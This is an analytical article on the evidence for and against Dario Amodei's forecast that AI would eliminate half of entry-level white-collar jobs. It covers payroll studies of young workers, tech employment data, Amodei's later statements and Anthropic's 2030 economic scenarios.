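A low unemployment rate doesn't prove that AI has eliminated no jobs, because growth elsewhere could hide the losses. Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, tried to separate the losses from the growth in a July 2026 essay. *Anthropic’s head of economics just explained why we haven’t seen a white-collar* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes how he compared unemployment among workers whose jobs contain many tasks that people use Claude to automate with unemployment among workers in less exposed jobs. If AI were putting people out of work, the exposed workers should have been doing worse, but they weren't. McCrory added that there were about as many job openings as unemployed people, and wrote that he did not expect unemployment to be noticeably higher a year later, "at least not because of AI".

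He attributes this to AI's uneven abilities. Every occupation in the Labor Department's database includes tasks that Claude does not handle, so people still have to direct it and catch its errors. In March, he and Maxim Massenkoff had also found that people use AI for only a fraction of the work it could do, according to Fortune (2026). Amodei would probably accept both points, since he too expects companies to adopt AI more slowly than it improves, but he thinks the delay will be short.

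If employers stopped hiring beginners but kept everyone else, McCrory's comparison would mostly miss it. Official statistics classify unemployed people by their last job, so a graduate who has never had one counts in the national rate but not in any occupation's. McCrory acknowledges that hiring of young workers in exposed jobs has softened. He also works for a company with an interest in reassuring research about jobs, though this research is awkward for its chief executive.

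Other studies of the whole economy support his view. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm with billions invested in AI, collected several in an essay, which *The AI job apocalypse is ‘unhelpful marketing, bad economics and worse history’* (Lichtenberg, 2026) summarized in May. In a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, more than 90 percent of firms estimated that AI had not affected their employment over the previous three years. A Census Bureau study found modest changes, split almost equally between increases and decreases. The firm had a financial incentive to pick studies that suited it, but the economists with the most worrying figures on young workers also find no widespread displacement.

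### Entry-level white-collar jobs

Those economists include Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford University, one of the five experts LeCun recommended. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers. The paper tracks the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026, covering 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers each month.

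They rank occupations by exposure, meaning how much of the work a language model could do, and divide them into five groups. Then they compare workers aged 22 to 25 in the two most exposed groups with workers of the same age in the other three, because a general slump in youth hiring should hurt young workers in all five groups. They also check older workers in the exposed occupations, who should also be hurt if those occupations are shrinking for reasons unrelated to age.

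Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of young workers fell by about 11 percent in exposed occupations and grew by about 10 percent in less exposed ones. Employment in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19 percent lower than if it had grown at the same rate as in the less exposed ones (89 versus 110 on an index starting at 100). Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

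This 19 percent replaces the better-known 13 percent from the first version of the study in August 2025. A revision that November gave 16 percent. Both earlier figures were regression estimates that adjusted for changes affecting a whole firm, whereas the new figure is a plain comparison. The new method gives a shortfall of 15 percent for July 2025, so the gap has grown by four percentage points since then, not the six suggested by comparing 19 with 13. In June 2026, Lichtenberg (2026) wrote in *The most reassuring argument about AI and jobs* that these workers had "experienced a 13% drop in employment". He used the oldest figure and described a shortfall relative to other young people as an outright fall.

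The young workers' main difficulty is getting hired. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that they have been leaving or losing jobs less often than before, in both exposed and unexposed occupations, while the gap in hiring has widened. VandeHei and Allen described the same sequence in 2025, in which employers stop hiring newcomers before they replace existing staff.

The falls are also concentrated where people use AI to do a task for them rather than help with it. This is the study's best evidence that AI has something to do with the gap, because high interest rates or remote work would not obviously produce that pattern. David George of Andreessen Horowitz objected that the same researchers had found more entry-level jobs where AI assists workers. But with more recent data on how people use Claude, the pattern for those jobs is mixed.

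Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the gap, and they raise most of the serious objections themselves. The exposed occupations employ more graduates. When the researchers adjust for education, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations falls from 18 percentage points to 9, and in a second sample it falls from 19 to a statistically insignificant 6. If something else has been hurting graduates, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, the smaller numbers are closer to AI's effect. But if AI is replacing knowledge that people learn at university, adjusting for education removes part of the effect they want to measure.

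Another objection is that the trend began before ChatGPT. During the pandemic, employment in the most exposed occupations rose about 13 points relative to the least exposed by mid-2020, and it has since fallen about 30. The first 13 points of that fall only reversed the pandemic gain. That reversal was complete by late 2022, so the other 17 points are harder to explain this way.

Interest rates explain little of the 18-point gap. The Federal Reserve began raising them in March 2022, months before ChatGPT was released, but higher rates hit occupations such as construction, where AI can do little, and adjusting for them leaves the gap unchanged. Adjusting for remote work reduces the gap to 15 points, although Lambert and Schindler, using online professional profiles and job advertisements, found that remote work explains much more of it.

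The most damaging objection is that the ADP sample may not represent the country. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths was about 13 points in the ADP records but only 2 points in the American Community Survey, a large national survey, with a margin of error that includes zero. ADP's clients in the sample are larger than typical firms, and new companies may be hiring the beginners whom older ones turn away. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, attribute much of the difference to education, health care and public administration, and part of it to the Census Bureau's revised population weights. They also cite government administrative data showing a similar pattern by age and industry. The direction of the result is probably right, but the 19 percent may be too high for the whole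 country.

Even at face value, the 19-point gap is far short of the half in Amodei's forecast. Fifteen of those points had appeared by July 2025, two months after Axios published the forecast, so only four can count as losses that he foresaw. If the gap kept growing at the same pace, it would reach about 36 percent by May 2030. Amodei expects the pace to quicken, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues make no prediction. Age is also an imperfect measure of seniority, and some of the exposed occupations, such as customer service, are borderline white-collar work.

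The study also shows how junior employment can fall without moving the national unemployment rate. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the sample, and 57 percent of them worked in the exposed occupations in 2022. A 19 percent shortfall in employment among those young, exposed workers amounts to about 1 percent of all jobs.

Lichtenberg also reports in his June article that finance and information services, where many graduates have traditionally found their first jobs, had lost an average of 9,000 jobs a month since 2023, compared with a gain of 44,000 a month before the pandemic. The losses come to nearly 400,000 jobs by mid-2026, but the figures cover all levels of seniority together and don't show how many of those jobs were junior or how many AI had taken over.

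He reports that entry-level positions across professional services have fallen 29 percent since January 2024. He names no source, and "positions" may mean advertised vacancies. He also cites an analysis by the accounting firm PwC of more than a billion job advertisements. It found that entry-level jobs in highly exposed occupations had become seven times as likely to require skills that used to come later in a career, such as strategic decision-making. If so, some jobs that employers still call entry-level are no longer open to beginners, and a count of job titles would not show that loss.

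### Tech jobs

The tech-jobs version has the least support. CompTIA still counted 5.9 million people in tech occupations in May 2026, so tech employment has not fallen by half.

Employment looks weaker at technology companies than in technical occupations. Employment in the information industry was still trending down in February 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, and the industry lost more jobs in August. But the Bureau's "information" category includes film studios, publishers and telephone companies, and excludes firms that design computer systems for others. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic dig in against each other on AI jobs apocalypse* reports nearly 8,000 layoffs at Meta and says Coinbase, Block, Pinterest and Shopify linked their restructuring to AI. Sophia Velastegui, Microsoft's former chief AI officer, told Axios that layoffs help pay for AI and that AI was becoming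 a convenient explanation for any cut. LeCun had made much the same point in April when he called AI a scapegoat.

Meanwhile, openings for software engineers on the job site Indeed were up more than 18 percent from a year earlier, although openings of all kinds were down 4.3 percent. Openings don't measure employment, and a one-year rise doesn't show whether demand is back to its earlier level. Still, employers would be unlikely to advertise for more programmers if they expected to need half as many.

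Brynjolfsson and colleagues used software developers in January 2026 to illustrate falling employment among young workers. But when they drop computer occupations from the payroll study, the gap for workers aged 22 to 25 is essentially unchanged, and it is only slightly smaller without technology firms. The evidence points to trouble for junior workers across many kinds of exposed office work, which fits what Axios had written better than summaries that describe the forecast as one about tech jobs.

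### Whether Amodei withdrew the 50 percent

Amodei gave his clearest answer in an interview with Emily Chang that Bloomberg released on 17 June 2026. The transcript is *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026). The interview apparently took place on 30 April, less than two weeks after LeCun's first post. Fortune printed a photograph from it with that date in the caption. Chang quoted the forecast about half of entry-level white-collar jobs and asked whether it was still 50 percent or higher.

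Amodei gave no number. He complained that his remarks "always get cut out of context to three seconds", and said he had meant that he didn't know what would happen, but that his forecast was "an order of magnitude for how crazy things could be". He described his view as "still the same order of concern".

Treating 50 percent as an order of magnitude makes the forecast much looser, since it would be about right even if the true figure turned out to be 20 or 90. It also understates how firmly he had made the forecast. He did tell CNN in 2025 that the impact was hard to estimate, but in his January essay he wrote that AI "will disrupt" 50 percent of these jobs, without calling the number rough. His complaint about clips is fair, given what had just happened on X.

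In the same interview he guessed that the software industry would get "larger, not smaller", though with some big losers. He meant the size of the business, which could grow while employing fewer people. He said AI was making most software engineers at Anthropic more productive, but that for some it might already be better to let the AI do the work. He also said there was strong demand for engineers who work directly with customers, though not every programmer would fit that role. He did not predict in these remarks that half of all tech jobs would disappear.

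Five days after the apparent taping, Amodei shared a stage in New York with Jamie Dimon, the chief executive of JPMorgan Chase, and brought up the Jevons paradox. The economist William Stanley Jevons observed in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had increased coal use, because people found many new uses for the cheaper power. Similarly, if AI makes legal work cheaper, clients may want so much more of it that law firms need as many lawyers as before.

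Whether that happens depends on how strongly demand responds to price. Suppose AI multiplies each worker's output by A, the price falls in proportion, and a 1 percent cut in price raises sales by about ε percent. Employment is then multiplied by

A^(ε − 1)

With A = 10, employment stays the same if ε = 1, doubles if ε = 1.3, and falls by about two thirds if ε = 0.5. The paradox therefore doesn't always hold. It may hold for lawyers in general while first-year associates lose out because AI now does their document review.

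Lichtenberg presented Amodei's remarks as a change of narrative, but Amodei's example of a job that AI has 90 percent automated was already in the January essay. Amodei also immediately said that AI was moving faster than earlier technologies and might strain the economy into "this big disruption". He sounded more hopeful than he had a year earlier, but he didn't say that the 50 percent figure was wrong.

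In June, Amodei returned to a darker outlook in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, where he writes that there is "a decent possibility" of "significant enduring job loss" despite everyone's efforts. He adds that this may be "an intrinsic property of the technology" because AI broadly replicates human thinking. In a footnote, he warns that AI's pace may overwhelm the Jevons paradox. His passage on jobs does not include the 50 percent figure, a deadline or an unemployment rate.

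Amodei's new wording drops the number that made headlines in April but is clearer about how long the job losses would last. In 2025 Axios had written of a "spike" in unemployment, which could be temporary. "Enduring" job loss is much closer to the long-term mass unemployment that LeCun says technology never causes, so the two men now disagreed more plainly than before.

Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published alongside the essay of the same title, proposes government responses to unemployment of roughly 5 percent, 10 percent and an "unprecedented" level. It does not estimate how likely each level is, and says of displacement that "we cannot say how much" there will be. Ten percent is the bottom of the range Axios published. Taken literally, "unprecedented" would mean more than the roughly 25 percent that economists estimate for 1933, which is above the top of that range.

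Nick Lichtenberg gave conflicting accounts of Amodei's revisions in Fortune. He wrote on 29 June that Amodei had "walked back" his prediction, but on 24 July that Amodei had "moderated somewhat" in May and "reescalated" in June. The July account is better, but it leaves out the interview apparently taped on 30 April, in which Amodei was already both worried and hopeful that people would adjust. The omission makes his views look more changeable than they probably were.

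The June article also groups Amodei with Sam Altman of OpenAI, who did retract his forecast. Axios reports that Altman said he was "delighted to be wrong", having expected AI to have eliminated more entry-level white-collar jobs by then. Amodei has said nothing similar. He stopped repeating the 50 percent figure, and when Chang asked him about it directly, he neither reaffirmed nor withdrew it.

Reporters kept presenting the forecast as news. On 25 November 2026, Puri (2026) wrote in *Anthropic CEO Warns AI Could Trigger Serious Employment Crisis Within Five Years* that Amodei had warned AI could replace "some" entry-level white-collar jobs. The phrase "serious employment crisis" comes from the old Fox interview, so the article probably repeated that material, a year and a half after Amodei may first have said it.

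### When the forecast can be judged

Counted from the Axios column, the five years end in May 2030. The earliest date in the forecast's range was May 2026, and unemployment the following month was 4.2 percent, the same as when the column appeared. That rules out the fastest version of the forecast but not the slower ones. To reach 10 percent by May 2030, the rate would have to rise by about 0.14 points a month from its November level. It rose faster than that between December 2007 and October 2009, going from 5 to 10 percent in 22 months.

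In September 2026 Anthropic's economists published three scenarios for 2030. The team included Anton Korinek, who had defended the plausibility of Amodei's warning on CNN in 2025 and had since joined the company. The figures below come from Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026) and Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*

| Scenario | Share of tasks using AI | Output compared with no AI | White-collar employment | Unemployment |
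|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | 4% | +1.6% | Little effect | Little effect |
| Substantial | 12% | +8.3% | Down about 4% | 4.6% |
| Extreme | Nearly a third | +32% | Down more than 20% | Nearly 12% |

Only the extreme scenario reaches the range Axios published, and only the lower part of it. That scenario would probably require self-improving AI systems and annual growth reaching 15 percent. A one-fifth fall in white-collar employment could still eliminate half of entry-level jobs, if those jobs make up no more than two fifths of the total and junior workers bear the losses. None of the scenarios comes near 20 percent unemployment, but Anthropic's model leaves out recessions, including any that unemployed office workers might cause by spending less.

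Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, two more of the economists LeCun recommended, were among those who commented on a draft. Anthropic did not ask reviewers to endorse the results. Some reviewers thought the extreme scenario was better read as a thought experiment, while others thought the modest one understated what was already visible. Anthropic doesn't identify who held each view.

Korinek told Axios that the next year or two should show how fast AI is improving and spreading, although an unrelated economic shock could obscure the signs. Even in 2030, the 50 percent figure will be harder to check than the unemployment rate, because nobody has agreed on which jobs to count or whether to subtract new ones. McCrory's forecast, which runs to July 2027, is easier to check.
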